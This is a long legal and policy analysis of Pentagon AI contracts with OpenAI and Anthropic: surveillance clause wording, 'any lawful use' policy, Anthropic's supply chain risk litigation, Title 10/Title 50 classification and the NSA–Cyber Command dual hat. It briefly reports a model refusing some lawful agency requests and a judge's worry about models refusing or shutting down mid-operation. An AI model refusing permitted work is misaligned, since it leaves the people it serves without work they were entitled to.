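OpenAI's agreement also contains an activity limit, but its reach depends on a few words. The February version barred "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* that this left out information anyone could obtain. Anthropic had asked the department to rule out bulk collection of such information, including location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers, but the department refused.

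OpenAI added two sentences on March 2. The first prohibits anyone from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", "consistent with applicable laws". In the second, the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data it has bought.

Suppose an analyst at a combatant command is looking for a foreign agent in Chicago. The command has bought a month of phone location records for the city, and the analyst asks the model which phones had been at both a consulate and a union hall. The model lists 300 phones, nearly all belonging to Americans. Most people would probably call this domestic surveillance, but the department's lawyers could argue that the contract allows it.

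They could begin with the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" and argue that the analyst meant to find a foreigner and the Americans only turned up in the results. The government has long experience with this argument. Section 702 of FISA forbids intentionally targeting anyone known to be in the United States, but the NSA still gathers Americans' messages to foreign targets. In 2011 the surveillance court approved rules that let the agency use Americans' phone numbers and email addresses to search what it had collected.

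Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, warns in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the word "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition", because compliance would depend on how the department describes a task rather than on what the task reveals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar objection, noting that the government has insisted for years that it collects Americans' communications only incidentally.

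The meaning of "surveillance" is also open to argument. FISA defines electronic surveillance mainly as acquiring communications with a device, and the analyst only examined records that the command already had, so this might not count as surveillance. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel who doubted that OpenAI's contract excluded the NSA, raised this possibility in March. He added that "tracking" and "monitoring" could mean following someone over time, which would not cover a single question about past movements.

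The published text does not define "personal or identifiable information" either. Commercial location files often identify a phone by an advertising number rather than by its owner's name. The department could argue that such a file is anonymous even if a model could work out the owner's name from where the phone spends each night. The usual definition of "U.S. persons" also leaves out people on temporary visas, so a foreign student living in Chicago may have no protection under the clause.

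The opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", could weaken the whole prohibition. Tillipman thinks they might reinforce it, but given the rest of the published agreement, she reads them less protectively, as a reference back to laws that the department itself interprets. On that reading, the contract permits the Chicago search if FISA and Executive Order 12333 do.

Carson also objected to the phrase "the Department understands", which he considered weaker than a plain statement that the clause prohibits something. This seems the least serious of the problems, because the department would find it awkward to tell a court that it had understood something other than what it recorded in the contract.

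Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, was less critical. He said the March wording on surveillance "seems like a significant improvement." He has a good case, because the February clause arguably did not cover purchased data at all, while the March one mentions it explicitly. An officer who used such data to follow a named American journalist for a month would break the March clause on almost any reading.

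The clause is therefore better at preventing the targeted tracking of one American than at preventing a search through the records of thousands. Critics of the agreement were mainly worried about such mass searches.

To strengthen it, Tillipman suggests that the contract could either define domestic surveillance to include information about Americans that a task will foreseeably produce, or set procedures for handling that information whenever it appears. Another approach would be to restrict the data itself, for example by keeping the model away from any bulk file known to consist mostly of Americans' records, so that the analyst's purpose would matter much less.

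Anthropic's request about bulk data was close to this, and the department turned it down. Days later it accepted OpenAI's reference to purchased data, in a sentence that prohibits only "deliberate" acts. EFF also cites reports that the department had offered to respect Anthropic's limits "as appropriate". The department seems to have been more willing to accept restrictions whose wording left it room to decide what they covered.

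### The case for any lawful use

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth set out the department's position in an AI strategy memo on January 9, 2026. According to Tillipman, he gave the department 180 days to include standard "any lawful use" language in all its contracts for AI services. He also told officials to choose models without "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That instruction could cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since the maker's training can cause a model to refuse a lawful request.

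The democratic argument for this policy is that voters can replace the President and Congress can change surveillance law, but nobody elects the executives of an AI company. The practical argument is that a commander planning an operation needs to know that a model will do the work, and would have trouble if each supplier had its own list of forbidden missions. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as Common Dreams reported.

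Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions" and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He and Hegseth disagreed about whether a company makes a military decision when it declines to sell its product for a certain purpose. A fixed limit that both sides know beforehand falls short of a veto over an operation, because a commander can plan around it or use another model.

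The department did have some evidence that Anthropic wanted a larger role. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, declared that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic had proposed a procedure for exceptions, under which the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer who had to call a company during an attack could reasonably see it as a veto, and a rigid ban would have interfered less. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

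The department's position applies to its intelligence agencies too. Hegseth's memo covers any department contract for AI services, including the NSA's. During the dispute he demanded access to Anthropic's models "for every LAWFUL purpose in defense of the Republic". The eight classified-network agreements of May 1 came well within the memo's 180 days, so they should follow the same rule. The department does not appear to have published their texts, and no exclusion of the intelligence agencies is publicly known.

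OpenAI's exclusion may still be compatible with the memo. A contract can permit every lawful use while limiting which offices may log in, and the instruction about usage policies refers to "military applications". A department lawyer could argue that excluding the NSA did not restrict those applications. This may be why the department could reassure OpenAI about the NSA so soon after rejecting Anthropic's terms. The argument would be much harder to make if the exclusion covered Central Command's intelligence staff.

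The policy may spread to civilian agencies. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's routine purchasing, has drafted a similar clause. The draft would bar an AI system from refusing to produce data or analysis because of its vendor's "discretionary policies".

### What the law leaves open

Amodei's main reply was that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. His example was the government buying, without a warrant, records of Americans' movements and web browsing. Until recently, the labor needed to study those records limited what the government could do with them. If an analyst took one working day to profile one person, a million profiles would take about 4,000 years of work. AI could remove most of that limit without any change in the law.

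An OpenAI spokesperson gave Axios a more reassuring account of existing rules, saying the military could use publicly available information only for authorized national security missions, under strict oversight and privacy limits. But these rules restrict the purpose of a search more than its size, so an authorized mission can still involve the records of a million people.

Outsiders may also find it difficult to learn how the government interprets the law. The NSA's collection of Americans' phone records is the clearest example. The statute let the government obtain records that were "relevant" to an investigation. In 2006 the surveillance court secretly accepted that practically everyone's call records were relevant, because a complete collection would include some records that investigators needed. The public learned of this from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Two years later a federal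 appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorized the program, and Congress ended it.

A court and Congress eventually acted, which can be seen as the legal system correcting itself, but they did so only after a leak, years after the collection began. Until then, a vendor that had promised to permit any lawful use would have had little basis for objecting.

Shortly after signing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was worried about a later dispute with the department over what was legal, according to Axios. He said OpenAI would take on that fight if it had to. Tillipman doubts that a vendor could do much while one was under way, because the government acts on its own interpretation and disputes take months or years to resolve.

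Tillipman and EFF agree with the department that a company should not decide how much privacy Americans have, but they disagree with it about whether current law is good enough. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions, and EFF wants enforceable legal limits and more transparency. The department's democratic argument is most persuasive where Congress has considered a practice and allowed it. It is weaker for AI analysis of purchased data, which Congress has barely addressed.

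### The supply chain risk designation

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions as a condition of putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its two bans. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

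On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On the morning of March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The department sent the formal notice later that day.

Hegseth made the designation under two statutes, which led to cases in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California overturned the Title 10 designation. She ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk of an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system. She blocked both Trump's ban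 on federal use of Anthropic's products and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The ruling gives activity limits only modest protection. Judge Lin accepted that the department is free to choose its AI vendors, so it could still refuse to buy from a company that insists on restrictions, provided it does not punish the company for its views.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found the decision reasonable given Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

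Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, which makes that danger look smaller. A model might still refuse a request because of its training, and Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Katsas's concern is a better argument against refusals built into a model than against a contract clause, which cannot make a model shut down.

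Both cases were unresolved in the fall. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government's appeal of a March injunction was still open in October, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

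For now, a vendor that wants an activity limit risks losing much more than one contract. The department might also buy from a competitor. According to Tillipman, Altman told employees in March that he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA has brought no comparable penalty, so vendors may find excluding an agency attractive even if it restricts less.

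### Limits in statute

Congress could protect companies that refuse the department's terms. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defense bill for the coming year would stop the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic, so the change might have to cover both to work. This change would make it safer for vendors to propose activity limits, but the department could still reject them, and the provision would not itself restrict surveillance.

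An older bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would have restricted the government directly by barring law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain data about Americans that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Because the bill named kinds of agencies, it may not have applied to a combatant command such as Special Operations Command, a gap much like the one OpenAI left.

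A statute that prohibited an activity throughout the government would avoid this gap. It would apply whichever company supplied the model, and it would last longer than a two-year contract. Tillipman favors public law over contracts partly for these reasons. But Congress would have to choose its words carefully, since the phone records program depended on a broad reading of the word "relevant" in a statute.

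### Where the three views part

Supporters of agency exclusions, activity limits and any lawful use disagree partly about who should have the power to set limits. They also rely on different assumptions about how the department works, which raise four factual questions:

- Can lawyers reliably classify an operation as military or intelligence work before anyone uses the model? An exclusion based on Title 50 needs them to. An activity limit does not, and under any lawful use the classification matters only where the law itself depends on it.
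- Are the excluded agencies separate enough from the department's other organizations? If the NSA shares leaders, staff and systems with Cyber Command, a vendor may be unable to supply one without supplying the other. An activity limit would apply to both.
- Do data and requests stay with the organization that is allowed to use the model? If a command can run the NSA's data through the model and send back the results, the agency benefits without having an account. An activity limit would still cover the work, but someone would have to know what the data contained.
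- Can a vendor detect a forbidden use and stop it? Agency exclusions and activity limits both depend on this unless the department polices itself. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described its restrictions as "a purely contractual limit". Any lawful use does not require the vendor to police anything, but it does require courts and Congress to learn what the government is doing.

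## Whether an operation can be assigned to one legal authority

If a contract excludes Title 50 work, a government official has to assign each task to Title 10 or Title 50 before anyone uses the model. National security lawyers have argued for decades about how well officials can do this. Much of the lawyers' best-known writing on the question followed the May 2011 raid in Pakistan that killed Osama bin Laden.

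Navy SEALs carried out the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden under Vice Admiral William McRaven, the head of the military's Joint Special Operations Command. Leon Panetta, then the director of the CIA, told PBS that it was a "Title 50" operation, which the President commanded through him, but he also called McRaven "the real commander". By Panetta's account, then, military personnel did Title 50 work under an admiral. A ban on AI use by "agencies like the NSA" would not have applied to them, but a ban on AI use in Title 50 work would have.

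### The debate over the two titles

In *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate* (2011), Andru Wall, a former legal adviser to US special operations forces, treats most of the debate as confusion. He holds that the two titles are "mutually supporting, not mutually exclusive". The Secretary of Defense can use powers from both at the same time. On this view, when officials call a mission a Title 10 operation, they mean only that the mission commander's authority comes from Title 10. The CIA can help with such a mission under its own authority, and soldiers can help with a CIA mission.

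Wall proposes classifying an activity by who carries it out and who assigned it. It is an intelligence activity if an element of the intelligence community carries it out on tasking from the Director of National Intelligence. If a Defense Department element does the same thing for the Secretary of Defense, it is a military operation or a military intelligence activity, and either Title 10 or Title 50 may supply the authority. If that element is outside the intelligence community, as Central Command's staff is, only Title 10 applies.

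Under this test, an NSA analyst who translates an intercepted call once for the Director and again for the Secretary could be doing two legally different things. The test doesn't clearly settle which authority applies when both officials want the translation. It also fits the bin Laden raid poorly, because the President gave that order through the CIA.

In *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (2012), Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, shares Wall's doubts about the labels but is more worried about the consequences. He describes a "convergence" in which the CIA began killing terrorists with drones, the military expanded its own secret operations, and the two started running missions together. The rules on presidential approval and on telling Congress treat intelligence collection, covert action and military activity as separate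 things. Chesney argues that as the three merge, more of the riskiest operations may fall outside those rules.

Chesney also points out that one operation may need authority under both headings. The CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan was a covert action, so it needed what people call Title 50 authority. It was also a sustained use of lethal force against a wartime enemy. The authority for that came from elsewhere, most obviously the 2001 law in which Congress authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. Assigning the campaign to only one of the two titles would therefore leave out part of its legal basis.

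Wall thinks the overlap does little harm because the people involved know where their authority comes from, but his own evidence is mixed. He acknowledges that special forces working with the CIA in Afghanistan and Iraq might ask which title they were operating under, and that the answer generally depended on whose money was being spent. In one incident in Afghanistan, military commanders at first refused to send a rescue team to five "CIA" men, not realizing that three of them were serving military officers.

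Joseph Berger's *Covert Action* (2012), in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, focuses on the chain of command in Section 162 of Title 10, which normally runs through the Secretary of Defense. The Senate asked Chuck Hagel about this rule before confirming him as Secretary in 2013, according to emptywheel's *Levin's Fifth Question*. The President can direct otherwise, so a SEAL team could work for the director of the CIA, but this removes the Secretary from the line of responsibility for people in uniform. It may also put them in more danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* reports that officials have warned that troops who take part in such activities could jeopardize their rights under the Geneva Conventions.

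Executive Order 12333 gives covert action to the CIA by default, but the President may choose another agency that is more likely to succeed. The military could therefore run a covert action through its ordinary chain of command, and people would probably still call it a Title 50 operation.

### The definition of covert action

Congress first defined covert action in statute in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. The definition is now in Section 3093 of Title 50 and has three parts:

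- The US government carries out the activity, which includes work by outsiders under its control.
- The activity is meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad.
- The government intends that its own role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged.

Almost any military operation abroad meets the first two conditions, so the third usually matters most. Wall reads it narrowly, as covering only the intention when the operation begins. A plan to admit the US role two years later would therefore be enough to keep the operation out of the definition. The government would not have to issue a press release, and it would not have to acknowledge anything if nobody asked about the operation. This reading is possible because the statute sets no deadline, but it would make the definition easy to avoid, since an official can always intend to acknowledge the US role eventually.

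An operation that meets all three conditions may still fall under an exception. One exception covers activities whose "primary purpose" is to acquire intelligence, so months of secretly watching a compound do not count as covert action. Others cover traditional counterintelligence, diplomatic, law enforcement and military activities, and routine support for some of them.

If no exception applies, the President must personally approve the operation in a document called a finding. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* bars every department from conducting a covert action without one. The finding must state that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and name the agencies taking part. In an emergency, the President can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours, but a finding cannot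 approve an action that has already happened.

The President must also tell the House and Senate intelligence committees, normally before the operation starts. In exceptional cases the President may tell only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of the two committees.

### The exception for traditional military activities

Section 3093 does not define "traditional military activities", but Congress explained the phrase in committee reports after negotiating with the White House. Chesney reconstructs that negotiation.

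The Senate intelligence committee's first version of the exception, in 1990, covered almost every use of uniformed forces, but only if the United States would acknowledge its role. Acknowledged operations were already outside the definition of covert action, so the exception added nothing. The Pentagon objected that it had long carried out deception, psychological operations and advance work for possible missions without calling them covert action.

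A second version allowed some unacknowledged operations, but only if an open military operation was already under way or would follow immediately. President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill, mainly for other reasons. The two sides agreed on a third version in 1991, as the Gulf War was creating situations closer to the Pentagon's examples.

Under the 1991 understanding, an unacknowledged operation qualifies if military personnel carry it out under a US military commander and it relates to hostilities in which the overall US role is or will be public. If the hostilities are anticipated but not yet under way, the President or the Secretary of Defense must have approved both the operation and "operational planning for hostilities".

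The second route is broad, because the military plans for many wars that never happen, often years ahead. Chesney thinks almost any activity against Chinese computer systems could count as preparation for a conflict that somebody has planned for. The high-level approval is a real safeguard, because a regional commander cannot give it. But once an operation qualifies this way, the rules on covert action do not require anyone to tell Congress about it.

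According to the same reports, both civilians and soldiers can provide "routine support". This includes hiding radios, renting a house and obtaining local currency for a later military operation, but not secretly recruiting foreigners to help US troops or swaying public opinion in the target country.

This explanation does not have the force of a statute. When Bush signed the bill, he wrote that he would keep the "historic missions of the Armed Forces" in mind when deciding what counted as covert action. Chesney expects officials to follow the committee reports anyway, because these disputes rarely reach a court and both branches know the history. The most important test therefore rests largely on an understanding between politicians, which a software company could not enforce.

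### The bin Laden raid with the facts changed

The bin Laden raid was a covert action. It was a US government activity meant to change conditions abroad, and according to Wall, officials did not originally intend to acknowledge it. The intelligence exception did not apply because the raid's main purpose was to kill or capture bin Laden, although the SEALs also took his papers and computers. The military exception did not apply either, because the chain of command ran through the CIA.

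Even for the bin Laden raid, it is uncertain whether the White House intended to keep the US role secret. President Obama announced the raid on television the same night, but the White House may have planned all along to announce a success and deny a failure. The definition of covert action has no rule for an intention that depends on the outcome.

If McRaven had instead reported to the Secretary of Defense, with the same SEALs, helicopters and secrecy, the raid would probably have been a traditional military activity. The United States was openly at war with al-Qaeda, though lawyers could argue about whether those hostilities extended to Pakistan. If they did not, the President's approval of the raid would have helped it qualify by the second route, as long as he or the Secretary had also approved planning for open hostilities. The raid would then have needed no finding, and the covert action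 rules would not have required anyone to tell the intelligence committees.

If the CIA had stayed in charge but the White House had planned to announce the raid whatever happened, it would not have been a covert action. Calling it a military operation would still seem odd, because the CIA would have been directing an intelligence activity, even though it involved shooting. The CIA would therefore have had to keep the intelligence committees informed.

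Suppose McRaven's SEALs, acting in secret under the Secretary of Defense, had gone after an arms dealer in a country where the United States was not fighting and had no plans to fight. The military exception would no longer apply. The raid would be a covert action, and the President would have to sign a finding, even though nobody from the CIA took part.

| Who commands | US role to be acknowledged? | Hostilities | Likely classification |
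|---|---|---|---|
| CIA (the actual raid) | No | Under way | Covert action |
| Military | No | Under way | Traditional military activity |
| CIA | Yes | Under way | Intelligence activity, but not covert action |
| CIA | No | None | Covert action |
| Military | No | None, but the President or Secretary has approved the raid and planning for hostilities | Traditional military activity |
| Military | No | None, and none planned | Covert action |

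Hostilities do not affect the raid's classification when the CIA is in command (first and fourth rows), but they do when the military is in command and the government intends to keep its role secret. A lawyer who knew only one of the three facts could not classify the raid, although a plan to acknowledge it would at least rule out covert action.

Even "hostilities" can mean different things in different laws. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its part in the Libyan war, including drone strikes, did not amount to hostilities under the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long hostilities can continue without approval from Congress. Chesney notes that the same reading, applied to the covert action rules, would shrink the military exception. An administration therefore has reason to read the word narrowly in one law and broadly in the other. In late 2025 the Trump administration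 took a position similar to Obama's about its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs from Venezuela.

The US campaign in Venezuela also mixed the categories. In October 2025 President Trump said publicly that he had authorized CIA operations there. On January 3, 2026, US special operations forces seized the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The raid resembled the one on bin Laden, but the military led it and Trump announced it within hours, so it does not look like covert action. Officials also described it as help with an arrest, which added a law enforcement label. The CIA's earlier work in the country might have been covert action or ordinary intelligence collection, depending on what its officers were there to do.

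Knowing which title of the U.S. Code an operation fell under would not always tell an outsider which rules applied. In September 2011 the Joint Special Operations Command, under the CIA's direction, killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda, in Yemen. Press reports suggested that the CIA's legal authority made it easier to act without the Yemeni government's consent. Chesney finds nothing in Title 50 that permits operations amounting to a use of force without such consent, and concludes that the difference in rules almost certainly came from separate orders issued by the White House and the Pentagon. Both sets of orders were secret, and the President could change either.

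### The dispute over who tells Congress

The Defense Department is usually the first to decide which of these labels applies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, the military can conduct operations "that resemble covert action" but that the department classifies as traditional military activities or "operational preparation of the environment". The latter is groundwork for a possible future mission, such as learning the roads around an airfield or finding people who might help.

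In a June 2009 report, the House intelligence committee accused the department of using the phrase wherever there was "the slightest nexus" to "a theoretical, distant military operation". It argued that secret intelligence gathering was escaping its oversight as a result, even though the diplomatic risks were the same as for any other spying. The committee threatened to change the law if the department did not keep it informed.

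Wall argues that there is no gap in oversight, because the armed services committees oversee everything the Defense Department does under Title 10 and special operations commanders regularly brief them. He accuses the intelligence committees of trying to extend their territory. But he concedes that Title 50 requires the President to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", while Title 10 has no similar requirement for the armed services committees.

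Chesney sides with the House committee. He points out that the military exception only removes an operation from the rules on covert action. A separate provision requires the government to report its intelligence activities, so a team's information gathering in a foreign port may count as a traditional military activity and still have to be reported to the intelligence committees.

Chesney has the better reading of the exception, but Wall's position remains arguable because the reporting duty is loosely defined. It covers "intelligence activities", which the U.S. Code (2015) defines only as including covert actions and financial intelligence. Wall can therefore argue that gathering information for the Secretary of Defense is a military operation and not an intelligence activity in this sense. As a result, experienced lawyers can disagree about whether the same team in the same port is doing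 intelligence work.

In 2003 the Senate intelligence committee tried to settle part of the question by proposing to treat unacknowledged military activity as covert action in any country where US forces had no open presence. The Pentagon and both armed services committees defeated the proposal. One official objected that putting a secret agent into Iran to prepare a hostage rescue was a traditional military activity, which the proposal would have turned into covert action.

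Congress has since narrowed the gap in a different way. Chesney had recommended that the armed services committees, rather than the intelligence committees, receive notice of secret military operations far from any battlefield. A law passed in December 2013, now Section 130f of Title 10, requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees within 48 hours after certain missions to kill or capture a particular person outside a declared war zone. The hypothetical bin Laden raid under the Secretary's command would probably require that notice today. The notice goes to the defense committees, not the intelligence committees, and arrives after the operation, when members can no longer object.

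### Secret operations in cyberspace

Computer operations are harder to classify than raids because the same access can be used for both spying and sabotage. Chesney uses the example of Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. A slightly different version could have sent back data on how the centrifuges were running and damaged them only when ordered. It would have been both collecting intelligence and preparing an attack, and neither would necessarily have been its primary purpose. Wall adds that one operator might find an enemy network, judge its importance and disable it within seconds, leaving lawyers no time to reclassify the operation between steps.

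In practice, the US government has had trouble assigning operations to one legal authority. In 2010 the CIA and the military disagreed over which of them should attack al-Qaeda's websites. The CIA called such attacks covert action, while the military regarded them as part of its counterterrorism mission. The Justice Department drafted an opinion that avoided deciding whether attacks outside war zones were covert action, according to Washington Post reporting that Chesney cites.

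Congress largely decided the matter for the military in 2018, in what is now Section 394 of Title 10. Under that section, a "clandestine military activity or operation in cyberspace" counts as a traditional military activity under the covert action law. The President or the Secretary must approve the operation, and it must serve one of several purposes, such as forming part of an approved military plan or deterring or defending against attacks on the United States. The section expressly includes operations "short of hostilities" and preparation of the environment, the label that the House committee had complained about nine years earlier.

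Suppose that a military operator hides code in a foreign port's computers during peacetime so that the United States could shut down the port's cranes in a war. Under the older test, lawyers would have had to connect the code to planned hostilities. Under Section 394, the operation needs only the right approval and a qualifying purpose, and the President does not have to sign a finding. The defense committees hear about such operations in quarterly briefings, and within 48 hours in some sensitive cases. If the CIA hid the same code for the same purpose, the operation would probably be a covert action.

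In 2019 Congress also classed clandestine military operations in the "information environment", which can include propaganda, as traditional military activities. Language models are well suited to that work. A vendor might exclude covert action to keep its model from writing messages for fake foreign newspapers, but the military could still lawfully do much the same thing as a traditional military activity.

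In Section 394, Congress made a category clearer by labeling operations that meet certain conditions as military, rather than by finding a natural difference between military and intelligence hacking. Part of the old problem remains, because an operator who enters a network mainly to read what is there may still be collecting intelligence. A contract that used the government's labels would change in meaning whenever Congress changed them.

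### What a contract could use

If a planner on McRaven's staff had asked a language model in early 2011 to find a pattern in three months of notes on who came and went at bin Laden's compound, the request would have been worded the same way in most rows of the table. The rows differ in who commands the operation, what officials intend to admit, and whether the country is at war in the relevant sense. The first two might be recorded only in classified papers or known only to a few people, so a vendor that read the whole request might still not know which title applied.

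The answer could also change after the planner had finished. The White House considered bombing the compound before choosing a raid, and an Air Force strike under military command might well have been a Title 10 operation. The same notes would have been useful for either plan. A contract that excluded Title 50 work would need a rule for tasks completed before the President chose a plan, and another for operations that draw on both titles.

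Officials would have some reason to assign an operation to the authority that permits AI use. Jeffrey Smith, a former general counsel of the CIA, observed that executive branch lawyers naturally lean toward Title 10 because it avoids a presidential finding and notice to Congress. Access to a good AI model would be another reason, though probably a minor one by comparison.

A vendor could set a more definite test by barring the model from any activity carried out under a written finding, which every covert action requires. The contract could also require the department to certify compliance. The few officials who had read the finding would know whether the ban applied. But a ban limited to covert action would still allow nearly all intelligence analysis.

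A broad definition of intelligence would cover too much. The House rule on its intelligence committee defines intelligence and related activities to include the analysis or "use" of information about a foreign country that bears on US defense. A contract with that wording would cover almost any officer who read about a foreign army before planning operations against it.

Defenders of a Title 50 exclusion can reply that commando raids and sabotage are rare, and that a distinction can be valid even when some cases are hard to classify. Tax officials argue about whether some workers are employees or contractors, yet most workers know which they are. The government also has to choose a budget, a chain of command and an approval process for each operation, so it must have some way to assign most operations to one authority or the other.

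The reply is right about much of the department's work. A truck repair schedule or an NSA report written for the White House can be assigned to one authority without a legal opinion. The large surveillance programs that worried OpenAI's critics are also fairly easy to assign, because the NSA ran them under Executive Order 12333 or FISA. A vendor concerned only with those programs could ignore most of the scholarship on raids and covert action.

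The claim that an operation can be assigned to one legal authority is less convincing for everyday intelligence analysis inside the Defense Department. Under Wall's test, a DIA analyst who summarizes reports for the Secretary may be acting under Title 10, Title 50, or both. The analyst's colleagues would all agree that this was intelligence work and that the analyst worked for the DIA. They might never have had a reason to ask which title the work came under, but a contract that excluded Title 50 work would force them to.

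## Whether Cyber Command and the NSA can be separated

A vendor that bars the NSA by name can ignore the dispute over titles of the U.S. Code, but it needs to know what counts as part of the agency. This is hardest to determine at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA and Cyber Command share a campus and, under the "dual hat" arrangement, a single leader. OpenAI has excluded the NSA but contracted with Cyber Command.

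### How one general came to lead both

The dual hat dates from 2005, before Cyber Command existed, when the Defense Department gave the NSA's director command of a small military unit that planned attacks on enemy networks. Cyber Command later absorbed that unit and another that defended the department's own networks. General Keith Alexander, who already ran the NSA, became Cyber Command's first commander in 2010. The NSA lent staff, equipment and other resources to the new command, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA's staff had spent decades getting into foreign communications, and the military had few other people who could do it.

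Cyber Command began as part of Strategic Command and became a full combatant command in 2018. All of its permanent commanders have also run the NSA. The current commander is General Joshua Rudd, an Army officer who spent decades in special forces. He took up both posts on March 20, 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026).

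The two posts come with different powers:

| | Commander of Cyber Command | Director of the NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Run military operations on computer networks | Collect foreign signals intelligence and protect government systems |
| Main legal basis | Title 10, especially Section 167b | Executive Order 12333, FISA and the National Security Act |
| Answers to | The Secretary of Defense | The Secretary of Defense, with intelligence priorities from the Director of National Intelligence |
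| Typical order | Disable an enemy's server | Read the messages that pass through it |

Section 167b of the U.S. Code, *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, puts the head of Cyber Command in charge of training cyber forces, preparing their budgets and submitting their requests for intelligence support. Rudd can therefore request intelligence as head of Cyber Command and decide how to supply it as director of the NSA.

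Section 167b, which sets out the commander's powers, does not authorize any activity that the department would have to report to the intelligence committees if it were carried out as an intelligence activity. If Rudd wants to read a foreign ministry's email only to learn what the ministry is planning, he needs another source of authority, which his job at the NSA can often provide. Disrupting the ministry's computers in a war would fall under the command, and Section 394 of Title 10 allows the military to prepare for such an operation in secret.

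### What the two organizations share

Some of the military's cyber units work for both organizations. Fleet Cyber Command, for example, is the Navy's part of Cyber Command and also runs the Navy's interception and code-breaking for the NSA, and a sailor there may do both kinds of work at the same desk.

Cyber Command is building its own systems for planning and carrying out operations, called the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture. In December 2022 Congress told the Defense Department to staff the offices in charge of them with experts from several organizations, including the NSA's Capabilities Directorate. It also ordered a review of how far Cyber Command's and the NSA's capabilities "should be joint, mutually available, integrated, or interoperable". So even the command's own tools may end up partly shared with the NSA.

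In other ways the command is independent, and it can clearly buy an AI model without the NSA's money or approval. It has its own procurement office, and the defense bill for fiscal 2026 provided about $314 million to operate and maintain its headquarters, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). It also has its own chief AI officer. The new one, Ronzelle Green, came from the NGA, according to Matishak's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (2026). The command's request for an effort called "AI for Cyber Operations" rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027.

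The NSA is moving closer to the military. In September 2026 Rudd gave it 30 days to begin replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. The aim is to get intelligence to battlefields faster, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). Officials had not settled how the changes would affect the agency's relationship with Cyber Command. If more NSA analysts work to commanders' timetables, a vendor will find it harder to supply AI to the commanders without also supplying it to the analysts.

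### What Congress requires before a split

Before Cyber Command and the NSA can have separate leaders, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must certify together that the split would not harm Cyber Command's performance. Executive Gov reported that this requirement comes from Section 1642 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2017.

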